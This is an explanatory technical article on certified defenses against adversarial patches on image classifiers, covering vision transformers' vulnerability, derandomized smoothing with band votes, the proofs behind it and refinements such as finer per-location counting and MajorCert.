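# Certified defenses against adversarial patches with vision transformers: voting over masked inputs and band-limited self-attention

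## Adversarial patches, vision transformers and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with chosen pixels to change an image classifier's output, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Patches suit physical attacks because a sticker on a road sign, a printed shirt or a pair of painted glasses frames covers only part of what a camera records. An attack that shifts every pixel slightly is hard to carry out with a physical object.

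A certified defense combines a classifier with a proof procedure. For a given image, the procedure tries to prove that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer, or that none can change it without being detected. Since 2021, researchers have built several such defenses on vision transformers, neural networks that cut an image into small squares and mix information between all of them.

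### The attacker

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) sets out the usual threat model, or what the attacker may do. The attacker may place one square of m × m pixels anywhere in the image and set each pixel in it to any valid value. The attacker also knows the classifier and every step of its defense. A guarantee against squares also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

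Most experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a size of 224 × 224 pixels. The usual patches are squares 23, 32 or 39 pixels on a side, which cover roughly 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. A 32 × 32 patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions and contains 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, so it is impossible to test a classifier against every possible patch.

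### Why surviving an attack is weak evidence

What a defender would like to know is the accuracy under the worst patch for each image. Chiang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \min_{p,\,l}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\right],$$

where A pastes patch contents p into image x at location l, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The bracket counts 1 if the classifier still gets the image right. An experimenter who runs an attack replaces the minimum with the worst patch that this attack happened to find. A better attack can only push the number down, so a tested accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and it may be a very loose upper bound.

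Chiang and colleagues showed how much a weak attack can overstate robustness, using two defenses that clean up the image before classifying it. Local Gradient Smoothing dampens regions where neighboring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Digital Watermarking masks regions where the classifier's error is highly sensitive to small pixel changes. Against an attack that ignored the clean-up step, with patches of 42 × 42 pixels (about 2% of the image in that set-up), the two defenses kept 78% and 56% accuracy, respectively. The researchers then adapted the attack to each defense. They computed gradients directly through the smoothing step. The masking step has no usable gradient, so they treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, and with 60 × 60 patches to 3% and 5%. These attackers could only place patches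 in the corners, which is less freedom than the full threat model allows.

Such an attack, designed around a known defense, is called adaptive, and adaptive attacks have broken several patch defenses. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) filters suspicious regions out of the image, and *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scrambles tokens that have unusual statistics. Both groups report accuracy under the attacks they ran, so accuracy under a stronger attack is unknown.

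A certificate covers every position and every possible content of the patch for one particular image, so it holds however strong the attacker's optimizer is. Chiang and colleagues obtained their certificates with interval arithmetic. For each patch position, they let every pixel under the patch take any value from black to white, keep all other pixels fixed, and propagate the resulting intervals through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is still above the upper bound for every other class, no patch at that position can change the label. The intervals widen from layer to layer, which makes the bounds loose, so the method can fail to certify images that are in fact safe. The transformer defenses instead compare votes over many partly hidden versions of the image.

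### What the accuracy figures count

Two numbers describe a certified defense. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked images that the defended classifier gets right. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it gets right and for which there is a proof that no patch of the stated size can change its prediction. Certified accuracy requires a correct prediction as well as a proof because a wrong prediction can also be provably stable.

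*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports a defended transformer with 69.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 38.3% certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches. Out of 1,000 images, it would classify 693 correctly, and 383 of those answers would come with a proof of robustness. Some of the other 310 may be safe even though the proof method is too weak to show it, and an attacker may be able to flip the rest. Accuracy under the best possible attack therefore lies between 38.3% and 69.3%. If an attack flipped 150 of the 310, the upper bound would drop to 54.3% and the lower bound would not change.

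The 383 proofs in this example are for *certified recovery*, which guarantees that the model outputs the correct label whatever the patch contains. *Certified detection* is a weaker guarantee that an attacked image produces either the correct label or an alarm. Detection schemes typically mask parts of the image and check whether the model's predictions agree.

Suppose a second system has detection certificates for 600 of the same 1,000 images. An attacker might still force an alarm on all 600. The certificates limit how often a wrong label can go undetected, but not how often the system refuses to answer, so its operator needs a way to handle the alarms. Certified recovery implies certified detection, but not the reverse, so 60% detection can't be read as an improvement on 38.3% recovery.

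Certified recovery works even though a deployed classifier sees only the patched photograph. If the proof succeeds on that photograph, it covers every image that differs from it only inside one m × m square. The clean original is one of those images, so it must get the same label.

### From pixels to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a standard language-processing network to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 224²/16² = 196 squares in a 14 × 14 grid. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, a common mid-sized version with 86 million parameters, the token also has 768 entries.

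Self-attention by itself does not depend on where a token came from, so the network adds to each token a learned vector for its place in the grid, called the position code. It also puts an extra token, the class token, in front, which brings the total to 197. The class token starts out the same for every image and ends up carrying the information for the decision.

The tokens pass through 12 layers in ViT-Base. Each layer first applies self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, and then runs a small two-layer network on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's previous value. Within these layers, information moves between tokens only through self-attention. After the last layer, the classification head reads only the class token and turns it into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

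The weights in the mix depend on the image. For each pair of tokens i and j, the network computes a score $Z_{ij}$ from a "query" vector belonging to token i and a "key" vector belonging to token j, and then normalizes the scores. In the simplified form that Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, use, the update reads

$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_{j=0}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}\exp(Z_{ik})},$$

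with N = 196 and the class token as number 0.

An exponential is never zero, so every weight is positive, and after a single layer every token, including the class token, contains some information from every other token. The scores determine how much, and an attacker who controls the pixels of a token square can influence those scores. With equal scores, each of the 197 tokens gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one attacked token has a score 5.3 above all the others, its weight rises to about a half, and with a lead of 10 it is above 99%. When that happens for many queries at once, the attacked token largely replaces the rest of the image in the weighted averages.

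A convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, computes each output from a small neighborhood of the previous layer, so a patch in one corner can affect the opposite corner only after several layers. Patches seldom line up with the token grid. A 32 × 32 pixel patch covers exactly four token squares if it is aligned with the grid, and touches up to nine otherwise.

### How vulnerable undefended transformers are

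In 2021 two groups measured whether this reach makes transformers easier to attack than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) tested pretrained models on 300 ImageNet images. For each image, the attack picked the token square to which the model's error was most sensitive and optimized its pixels without restriction. Attacking a single square cut ViT's accuracy from 88.7% to 13.6% and that of DeiT, a transformer trained more efficiently, from 85.7% to 17.3%. The convolutional ResNet-50 fell from 85.4% to 19.9%, and the larger ResNet-101 from 85.7% to 49.5%.

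The evidence against transformers here comes mostly from the comparison with ResNet-101. The gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is about eight images out of 300, and the models also differed in how they were trained. Joshi and colleagues also found that transformers did about as well as ResNets or better when the attacked squares were smaller than a token.

Gu and colleagues found that details of the training recipe can change a network's vulnerability considerably, so they trained DeiT-small and ResNet50 with exactly the same settings, and did the same for DeiT-tiny and ResNet18. The networks in each pair were similar in size and clean accuracy. They attacked only images that both networks classified correctly, aligned the attacked squares with the token grid, and measured the share of images whose predicted label changed. They repeated the test with natural corruptions, such as noise, in place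 of the attack.

| Network | 1 attacked square | 2 attacked squares | 4 attacked squares | 96 squares with natural corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% | 18.2% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% | 7.4% |
| ResNet18 | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% | 31.6% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 14.6% |

The transformers handled accidental damage about twice as well, but did clearly worse against an attacker. That weakness came partly from the attacked square's alignment with the grid. When Gu and colleagues put the square at a random position, the figure for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still worse than the ResNet's. Certified defenses must allow for any position, including aligned ones.

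There is decent evidence that self-attention is the cause. MLP-Mixer, which also processes images as square tokens but has no attention, changed its label on 31.4% of images, close to the ResNets. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local regions, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Dividing the scores $Z_{ij}$ by a constant above 1 also helped. This flattens the weights so that a single token can hardly dominate. ResNets were most vulnerable near the center of the image, but the location of the attack made little difference to DeiT, as one would expect if every token can reach every other directly.

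Later work mostly supports the mechanism but makes the ranking look less settled. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the takeover on DETR, a transformer that locates objects. The patch moved one key vector towards the cluster of queries, which drew nearly all attention to a single token and made the model miss the remaining objects. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), transformers again did worse than convolutional networks under an attack designed for transformers. However, two variants of the attack suggested that the ranking depends on how many pixels the attacker changes in a token square and by how much.

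Pre-training also matters a good deal. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four transformers that they had fine-tuned to classify whether an image contained people. The attacks' success rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%. All four models were base-sized and used 16-pixel squares as tokens, so the architecture can hardly explain the spread.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a more favorable result for transformers. It compared ten ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images and found that models with global attention were comparatively robust to patches combined with natural noise. But those patches came from an earlier collection, optimized against three older convolutional networks. An attacker who knows the model could optimize a patch against it directly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made a 40 × 40 patch under that stronger assumption and reduced an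 undefended ViT-Base's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%.

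## How a vote over image bands yields a proof

A patch can mislead a network only if the network receives the patch's pixels. Derandomized smoothing, introduced in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), uses this fact. It classifies an image many times, each time from one narrow strip, and returns the most common answer. A small patch touches only some of the strips, so if the most common answer leads by a wide enough margin, the patch cannot change the result, whatever it contains.

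### Casting and counting the votes

The procedure needs an image w pixels wide, a band width b and a base classifier, which is the network that casts the votes.

1. Keep the b pixel columns that start at column 1 and blank out the rest of the image.
2. Run the base classifier on the result and record its top class as one vote.
3. Move the starting position one column to the right and repeat, until every one of the w columns has been the start of a band. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
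4. Add up the votes and return the class with the most.

In symbols, if $x_j$ is the image x with only the band starting at column j visible, and f is the base classifier, then

$$n_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{w}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=c\right],\qquad g(x)=\arg\max_c\, n_c(x),$$

where $n_c$ is the vote count of class c and g is the defended classifier.

The wrap-around in step 3 gives every part of the image the same weight. With w = 224 and b = 19, it adds 18 bands that show one strip at the right edge and another at the left. Without them there would be 206 bands, and the pixel column at either edge would appear in only one band, while a column in the middle would appear in 19.

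To distinguish blank pixels from black ones, Levine and Feizi stored each color value v together with 1 − v, which doubles the number of channels from three to six. The two values add up to 1 for any real color, while a blank pixel has zeros in all six channels. Salman and colleagues later found this encoding unnecessary when they reproduced the results with zeros in the usual three channels. Both methods train the base classifier on images with all but one band blanked, because ordinary training doesn't include such images.

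### How many bands one patch can touch

Suppose an m × m patch covers columns i to i + m − 1. The band that starts at column j covers columns j to j + b − 1. They overlap exactly when the band starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than its first, which means

$$i-b+1\;\le\; j\;\le\; i+m-1.$$

This range contains m + b − 1 starting positions, so the patch reach is

$$\Delta=m+b-1.$$

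For example, suppose a 32-pixel patch covers columns 101 to 132 and the bands are 19 pixels wide. The 50 bands that start at columns 83 to 132 contain some of the patch. The other 174 bands contain exactly the same pixels as in the clean photograph. Moving the patch up or down doesn't change which bands it touches, because every band has the full height of the image. Moving it to the edge doesn't change the count either, because the bands wrap around.

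### Why the lead must exceed 2Δ

Let c be the winning class on the clean image x, let c′ be any rival, and let x′ be the same image with a patch. For every untouched band the base classifier gets the same input and returns the same class. At most Δ votes can differ, so

$$n_c(x')\ge n_c(x)-\Delta,\qquad n_{c'}(x')\le n_{c'}(x)+\Delta.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that the lead of c over c′ shrinks by at most 2Δ. Class c therefore still wins if

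$$n_c(x)>\max_{c'\neq c}n_{c'}(x)+2\Delta.$$

The factor is 2 because one corrupted band can switch its vote from c to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all Δ touched bands voted for c before the attack and vote for the strongest rival afterwards. Real images are often less vulnerable than this, and a tighter count can certify more of them.

Salman and colleagues use the inequality above. Levine and Feizi get a slightly stronger guarantee by breaking ties in favor of the class that comes first in the list. A lead of exactly 2Δ is then enough against any rival later in the list, because that rival would lose a tie.

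The proof requires only that the base classifier always return the same class for the same input. It does not depend on the network's weights, layers or training, so a researcher can replace a convolutional network with a vision transformer without changing the proof. Unlike in the interval method of Chiang and colleagues, a deeper network does not weaken the proof. The proof also holds against an attacker who knows every weight, because it already assumes that the attacker controls all Δ votes the patch can touch. The weights still strongly affect certified accuracy, since they determine how many images reach the required lead.

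The blanked pixels must not affect the computation at all. If a preprocessing step divided all pixel values by the image's average brightness before cutting out the bands, a patch could alter every band's input, and Δ would no longer limit the number of bands it can affect.

### The numbers at ImageNet size

With image width w = 224, band width b = 19 and patch width m = 32, a patch can intersect at most Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the winning class must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes for the prediction to be certified.

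Suppose 150 bands vote for "tabby cat", 30 vote for "lynx" and the remaining 44 vote for various other classes. The cat leads by 120 votes. The worst possible patch would switch 50 votes from the cat to the lynx, and the cat would still win 100 to 80. If the vote were instead 130 to 40, a lead of only 90, the same switch would put the lynx ahead 90 to 80. The system would still answer "tabby cat" for that image, but it could not certify the answer.

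The number of votes the winner needs depends on how the other votes split. If a single rival gets all of them, the winner needs 163 of 224. If they all go to different classes, 102 are enough. The table gives the requirement for several patch sizes at b = 19.

| Patch side m | Reach Δ | The lead must exceed | Votes needed against a single rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 41 | 82 | 154 |
| 32 | 50 | 100 | 163 |
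| 39 | 57 | 114 | 170 |
| 93 | 111 | 222 | 224 |

The last row is the limit of the method at this width. No lead can be larger than 224, so a certificate requires 2(m + 18) < 224, or m < 94. The largest certifiable square therefore has a side of 93 pixels and covers about 17% of the image, and certifying it takes a unanimous vote. (The tie rule stretches the limit to 94, but only for the first class in the list.)

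The defender doesn't have to choose m before the vote. A lead of L votes certifies the classification against every square with m < L/2 − b + 1, so the cat image, with its lead of 120, is certified against squares up to 41 pixels wide. Anyone relying on the certificate must still assume that a real attack stays within that size. Khanal and colleagues object that such assumptions about size and placement often fail in practice, as in medical imaging, where artifacts can be irregular or spread over several regions.

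A wider band shows the base classifier more of the image, but each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by two votes. Levine and Feizi tested different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel color photographs in ten classes, with 5 × 5 patches and one vote per band. Clean accuracy rose with width, while certified accuracy peaked at four pixels. Bands one pixel wide gave 72.3% clean and 50.9% certified accuracy, four-pixel bands gave 83.7% and 57.4%, and eleven-pixel bands gave 92.2% and 45.9%. The best width hardly depended on the patch size, which suggests that one trained network can defend against patches of many sizes.

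### One vote per band, or every class above a threshold

The original method used a different voting rule from the one in step 2. It normalized the base classifier's scores to add up to 1, and each band voted for every class whose normalized score exceeded a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, a band can vote for up to three classes, or for none if the scores are too spread out for any to exceed 0.3.

The same proof applies because each band still adds 0 or 1 to each class's count. A patch can therefore lower one count by at most Δ and raise another by at most Δ.

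Abstaining helps when many bands are uninformative. MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, is the extreme case, because a band beside the digit is often completely black. A network that must name a digit casts the same meaningless vote for every such band. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified 53.2% of images against 5 × 5 patches with θ = 0.3, but only 22.2% with one vote per band, using the best band width for each method. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 58.1% and 57.4%, probably so close because a strip of a photograph is rarely blank.

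The option to vote for several classes was meant for problems with many classes, where the right answer may often come second or third. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 and got between 12.0% and 14.5% certified accuracy on their validation images, but they reported no one-vote version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the option helps there. Salman and colleagues use one vote per band, which also avoids tuning the threshold θ.

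### Square blocks instead of bands

The visible region can also be a b × b square that slides over all h × w positions and wraps around in both directions. A patch overlaps such a block when their columns overlap and their rows overlap. There are m + b − 1 starting columns and m + b − 1 starting rows for which this happens, so

$$\Delta_{\text{block}}=(m+b-1)^2,$$

and the condition on the lead is otherwise the same. On a 224 × 224 image, the defender now has to collect 50,176 votes instead of 224.

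In theory, blocks look better than bands. With b = 75, one of the best block sizes that Salman and colleagues found on ImageNet, a 32 × 32 patch gives Δ = 106² = 11,236, so the winner needs a lead of about 45% of all votes. A 19-pixel band requires about the same lead, but it shows the base classifier only 4,256 pixels, while the block shows 5,625, about a third more.

Bands nevertheless give higher certified accuracy than blocks. Salman and colleagues tried a range of block sizes and spacings, but certified accuracy on their largest vision transformer was up to 5% lower than with bands, and using all 50,176 block positions didn't close the gap. Levine and Feizi had found the same on small images, where their best certified accuracy with blocks was 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and 44.0% on MNIST, compared with 58.1% and 53.2% with bands. Bands were also faster, taking 31 seconds to evaluate 5,000 CIFAR-10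 images, compared with 851 seconds for blocks.

The number of visible pixels is evidently a poor measure of how much a network can recognize. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi compared bands with blocks that showed slightly more pixels, and the base classifier was much more accurate on the bands. A likely reason is that a full-height strip crosses an object from top to bottom, while a block can land entirely on background. The direction of the bands also matters, as horizontal bands certified only 45.3% of the MNIST images.

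Showing several separate regions at once doesn't help either. Two separate one-pixel columns show as many pixels as one two-pixel band, but a patch is more likely to touch them. A 5-pixel patch touches 125 of the 378 possible pairs of columns in a 28-pixel-wide image (33%), but only 6 of the 28 two-pixel bands (21%). Certified accuracy on MNIST was 39.2% with the pair of columns and 53.2% with the band.

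### Sampling the votes instead of counting them all

Derandomized smoothing grew out of randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019) presented in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. It defends against sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change up to ρ pixels anywhere in the image. The base classifier votes on copies of the image that keep k randomly chosen pixels out of d and blank the others. The smoothed classifier returns the class most likely to receive such a vote.

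A random choice misses all the attacked pixels with probability $\binom{d-\rho}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$. The attacker can therefore shift the probability of any class by at most

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

This Δ is a probability and not a number of votes, but it plays the same role in the proof.

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, too many to try them all. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, using 1,000 random choices to guess the top class and 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on its probability that holds with 95% confidence. The certificate can therefore fail with a probability of up to 5%. It applies to the class that the complete set of choices would favor. A running system has to estimate that class by sampling as well, and it abstains when the top two classes are too close to tell apart.

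For sparse attacks, the method certified the median MNIST image against changes to any 8 pixels. On a sample of 400 ImageNet images, the median was 16 pixels.

A patch is a sparse attack with ρ = m², so randomized ablation covers patches in principle, but it leaves the base classifier too few pixels. A 32 × 32 patch changes 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image. To keep Δ below one half, the base classifier would have to recognize the image from at most 33 scattered pixels. A 19-pixel band overlaps the patch in 50 of 224 positions, or 22%. At that rate of overlap, randomized ablation could keep only 12 pixels, while the band keeps 4,256. The band can keep more because its pixels mostly hit or miss the patch together, while each scattered pixel adds another chance of hitting it. When Levine and Feizi applied randomized ablation to 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it certified 13.3% of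 images at best.

Using bands also removes the need to sample. There are only w bands, so the defender can classify every one and count the votes exactly, and the certificate holds with certainty. On CIFAR-10 this takes 32 runs of the base classifier, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomized ablation.

Levine and Feizi also tested a version that samples bands at random and estimates the probabilities as before, to separate the effect of exact counting from the effect of the bands. On CIFAR-10, this version certified 50.4% of images, while the exact count with one vote per band certified 57.4%. On MNIST, the figures were 16.3% and 22.2%.

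Most of that gain probably comes from a more lenient condition rather than from removing sampling noise. The sampling procedure bounds only the top class's probability $p_c$ and assumes that a single rival holds all the rest. It therefore requires $p_c > 1/2 + \Delta$, while the exact count requires only $p_c - p_{c'} > 2\Delta$ for every rival $c'$. In the ImageNet example, the stricter condition would require 163 of 224 votes however the other votes split, even in cases where 102 are enough under the exact count. Sampling noise on CIFAR-10 must have been small by comparison. With 32 bands, the true probability can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 samples estimate it to within about 1 point.

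A sampler could bound every class separately and use the more lenient condition, but all the bounds would then have to hold at the same time. They become looser as the number of classes grows, which is a serious handicap with 1,000 classes.

Sampling can also use contiguous regions. In *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) classify random crops of the image and take a majority vote. Their bound, too, depends on the limited number of pixels that a patch can influence. They describe the method as particularly effective when the patch undergoes affine transformations such as rotation or stretching, which can occur when a camera views a printed patch at an angle. They reported better certified accuracy and faster inference than the previous best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but Salman and colleagues describe the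 method's performance as similar to that of derandomized smoothing, with better guarantees under worst-case transformations of the patch.

### The first results, and what they cost

On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, derandomized smoothing reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy on test images, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the interval method. Its training took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, versus 15.4 hours for the interval method. On MNIST, the interval method had higher certified accuracy, 60.4% to 52.4%, but lower clean accuracy.

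The bigger advance was on ImageNet, where Chiang and colleagues had not expected their own method to work. With 25-pixel bands and θ = 0.2, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of 1,000 test images against 42 × 42 patches, at 44.6% clean accuracy. Local Gradient Smoothing kept about the same accuracy under an adaptive attack, but the certified figure is a guaranteed minimum.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their CIFAR-10 system directly. Votes have no usable gradient, so they optimized the patch against the average of the base classifier's scores and checked after each step whether the vote had changed. The defended system was much more accurate under this attack than an undefended network, and its accuracy stayed above the certified bound, as the certificate guarantees. They then tried an attack that changes every pixel slightly. The certificate doesn't cover this attack because it affects all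 the bands at once, and the defended system did somewhat worse against it than the undefended network.

The method can work better with a convolutional network than the original ImageNet results showed. Salman and colleagues re-ran it with the same type of network, a ResNet-50, but started from pretrained weights and stopped training before the network overfitted to the bands. Their version, with 19-pixel bands, raised certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches from 14.0% to 18.3% and clean accuracy from 44.4% to 51.5%.

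Speed remained a problem. Levine and Feizi needed about 2.5 seconds of processor time per ImageNet image, spread over four graphics processors. On newer hardware, Salman and colleagues measured 149.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds. The ratio is 223, close to the 224 expected from running the network once per band. A convolutional network does as much work on a band as on a full image, even though more than 90% of the band input is blank.

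## Which patches the vote covers, and how to prove more from the same votes

The certificates described so far are for one square patch, but the proof requires only an upper limit on the number of bands the patch touches. With vertical bands, that number depends only on the patch's width. A certificate against a 32 × 32 square, which covers 2% of an ImageNet image, therefore also holds against a full-height strip 32 pixels wide, which covers 14%. It also holds against several separate patches if they all lie within the same 32 columns.

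### Narrow and wide patches

Wide patches are much harder to certify against than tall ones. When b = 19, a vertical strip 1 pixel wide and 224 tall touches 19 bands, so a lead of more than 38 votes is enough for a certificate. A horizontal strip 224 pixels wide and 1 tall has the same area, 0.45% of the image, but it touches all 224 bands, so even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested rectangular patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy of column bands fell close to 0% against patches 24 pixels wide and 1 tall, or 12 wide and 2 tall, although the same method certifies more than half of the images against 5 × 5 squares. Accuracy drops because wider patches touch more bands. With four-pixel bands, the 24-pixel-wide patch touches 27 of the 32 bands.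 The 12-pixel-wide patch touches 15, so certification requires a lead of more than 30 votes out of 32. Metzen and Yatsura see no reason why an attacker would prefer squares, so they do not accept column bands as a general defense against patches.

Their own system, BagCert, certified at least 40% of the images whatever the rectangle's proportions. It is a convolutional network with 32 × 32 outputs, so a single run produces 1,024 votes. Each vote depends only on a small square of the image, 7 × 7 pixels in the best version. The 24 × 1 patch can affect (24 + 6) × (1 + 6) = 210 votes, or 21%, and a 5 × 5 square can affect 121, or 12%.

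Sliding blocks have the same advantage over bands on ImageNet. With 75-pixel blocks, the flat 224 × 1 strip touches 224 × 75 = 16,800 of the 50,176 blocks. The winning class must then lead by about 67% of the votes, which is difficult but possible. The finding that bands beat blocks therefore holds for square patches but would reverse for wide, flat ones.

Other defenses have been tested on a wider range of patch shapes. Chiang and colleagues, who used interval certificates, found that robustness carried over surprisingly well from one shape to another. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which hides only a small window of the image, includes a test against all rectangles that cover 1% of the pixels. Column bands would certify no images in that test, because such a rectangle can span the full width of the image.

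A defender who expects wide patches can use horizontal bands, for which only the patch's height counts. Tall patches then become the problem.

### Several patches at once

For patches in different places, the defender has to add up the number of bands each patch can touch. Two separate 32-pixel squares can touch 100 of the 224 bands, so the winner needs a lead of more than 200 votes. If a single rival gets all the other votes, the winner needs at least 213. One 45 × 45 square has about as many pixels as the two patches together, but it requires a lead of only more than 126 votes. Three 32-pixel squares can touch 150 bands, which would require a lead of more than 300 votes, and there are only 224 bands.

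Splitting a patch helps the attacker because each separate piece touches b − 1 more bands than its width in pixels. A single pixel touches 19 bands, and six pixels spread across the image touch 114, more than half of them. If the attacker controls a majority of the votes, no way of counting them can certify the image. The vote therefore cannot rule out that six pixels would fool the classifier, though they might not. Defenses with small masks handle this case better, and *PatchCleanser* reports certificates against two separate patches of 1% each.

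### Counting the votes at each location

The rule from the previous section requires a lead of more than 2Δ because every band the patch touches might have voted for the winner. But the defender has the actual votes and can check at each location whether they all did.

Let ℓ be a possible location of the patch, B(ℓ) the set of bands it touches there, and $a_c(\ell)$ the number of votes for class c among those bands. The attacker cannot change the other $n_c-a_c(\ell)$ votes for c. A rival c′ also keeps its votes from outside B(ℓ), and in the worst case it gains every vote inside. For the patched image x′ this gives

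$$n_c(x')\ge n_c-a_c(\ell),\qquad n_{c'}(x')\le n_{c'}-a_{c'}(\ell)+|B(\ell)|.$$

Class c is therefore certain to win if, for every location ℓ and every rival c′,

$$n_c-a_c(\ell)\;>\;n_{c'}+|B(\ell)|-a_{c'}(\ell).$$

Rearranging the terms gives a condition on the lead, $n_c-n_{c'}>|B(\ell)|+a_c(\ell)-a_{c'}(\ell)$. The right-hand side is at most 2Δ, and it equals 2Δ only if the patch touches Δ bands that all voted for c. Every image that passes the 2Δ rule therefore passes this condition, as do some images that fail the 2Δ rule.

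Suppose, for example, that there are 20 bands, numbered 0 to 19 and arranged in a ring, and a patch can touch any 6 neighboring ones. Class c has 14 votes, and three rivals have 2 votes each, at positions 0, 3, 6, 10, 13 and 16. The 2Δ rule can't certify the image because c would need more than 2 + 12 = 14 votes. But any 6 neighboring bands include at least one that voted for a rival, so the patch can take at most 5 votes from c, leaving it with at least 9. A rival can reach at most 2 + 6 = 8, so c still wins and the defender can certify the image.

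The finer count helps most when the dissenting votes are spread evenly across the image. In the previous section, an image with 130 votes for "tabby cat" and 40 for "lynx" could not be certified against a 32-pixel patch. The finer count certifies it if cat votes outnumber lynx votes by less than 40 in every run of 50 neighboring bands, and every other class has fewer than 30 votes in total. An even spread would easily meet this condition, since 50 bands contain 29 cat votes on average. If all the cat votes are side by side, however, the patch can affect 50 of them at once and the finer count gains nothing. Votes in real photographs probably cluster a good deal, because neighboring bands share 18 of their 19 pixel columns and will often agree.

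Metzen and Yatsura compared the two rules on the same trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the finer count added about 3 percentage points of certified accuracy, and their best network reached 60% against 5 × 5 patches. On ImageNet, with 32 × 32 patches, certified accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.9%. Clean accuracy stayed the same, because the finer count changes the proof but not the predictions.

For transformers, the finer count and the 2Δ rule have been compared only indirectly. Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% of ImageNet images with ViT-Base, 19-pixel bands and the 2Δ rule. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their own ViT-Base for the same bands and certified 41.0% with the finer count. Their model's clean accuracy was also one percentage point higher, so the finer count may not explain the whole difference.

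The extra work is small. With upright bands, a 32-pixel patch has only 193 locations to check. As the patch moves one pixel to the right, one band leaves B(ℓ) and another enters, so a running total is enough to update the counts without rerunning the base classifier. Metzen and Yatsura noticed no increase in certification time.

If an attacker can set every touched vote at will, no other count can certify more images from the same vote, because wherever the condition fails, the attacker can give all the touched votes to one rival and at least tie it with c. To certify more images, a defender has to limit what the patch can do inside a touched band, change the vote, or accept a weaker guarantee. Metzen and Yatsura suggest using interval arithmetic to bound the patch's effect inside a band, but they did not try it.

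PatchGuard, another defense from 2021, discards each class's votes from a run of neighboring bands before it compares the totals. This reduces the influence of a patch but also removes some votes the patch did not affect. In the tests by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, it raised certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches from 41.0% to 43.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. The length of the discarded run has to match the expected patch size. Salman and colleagues call the guarantee brittle because it fails completely against patches even slightly larger than expected.

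### MajorCert

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced MajorCert, which takes a vote among three defended classifiers. One uses vertical bands, one horizontal bands and one square blocks, and each has its own trained network. Each classifier counts its votes as usual and returns one label, and the system returns the label that most of them chose.

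1. If at least two of the three classifiers pass the 2Δ rule for the same label, certify the image.
2. Otherwise, go through all patch locations. At each one, use the finer count to list every label that the patch could make each classifier return, including the label it returns now.
3. Form every combination that takes one label from each of the three lists. Certify the image if the majority label is the same in all combinations at all locations.

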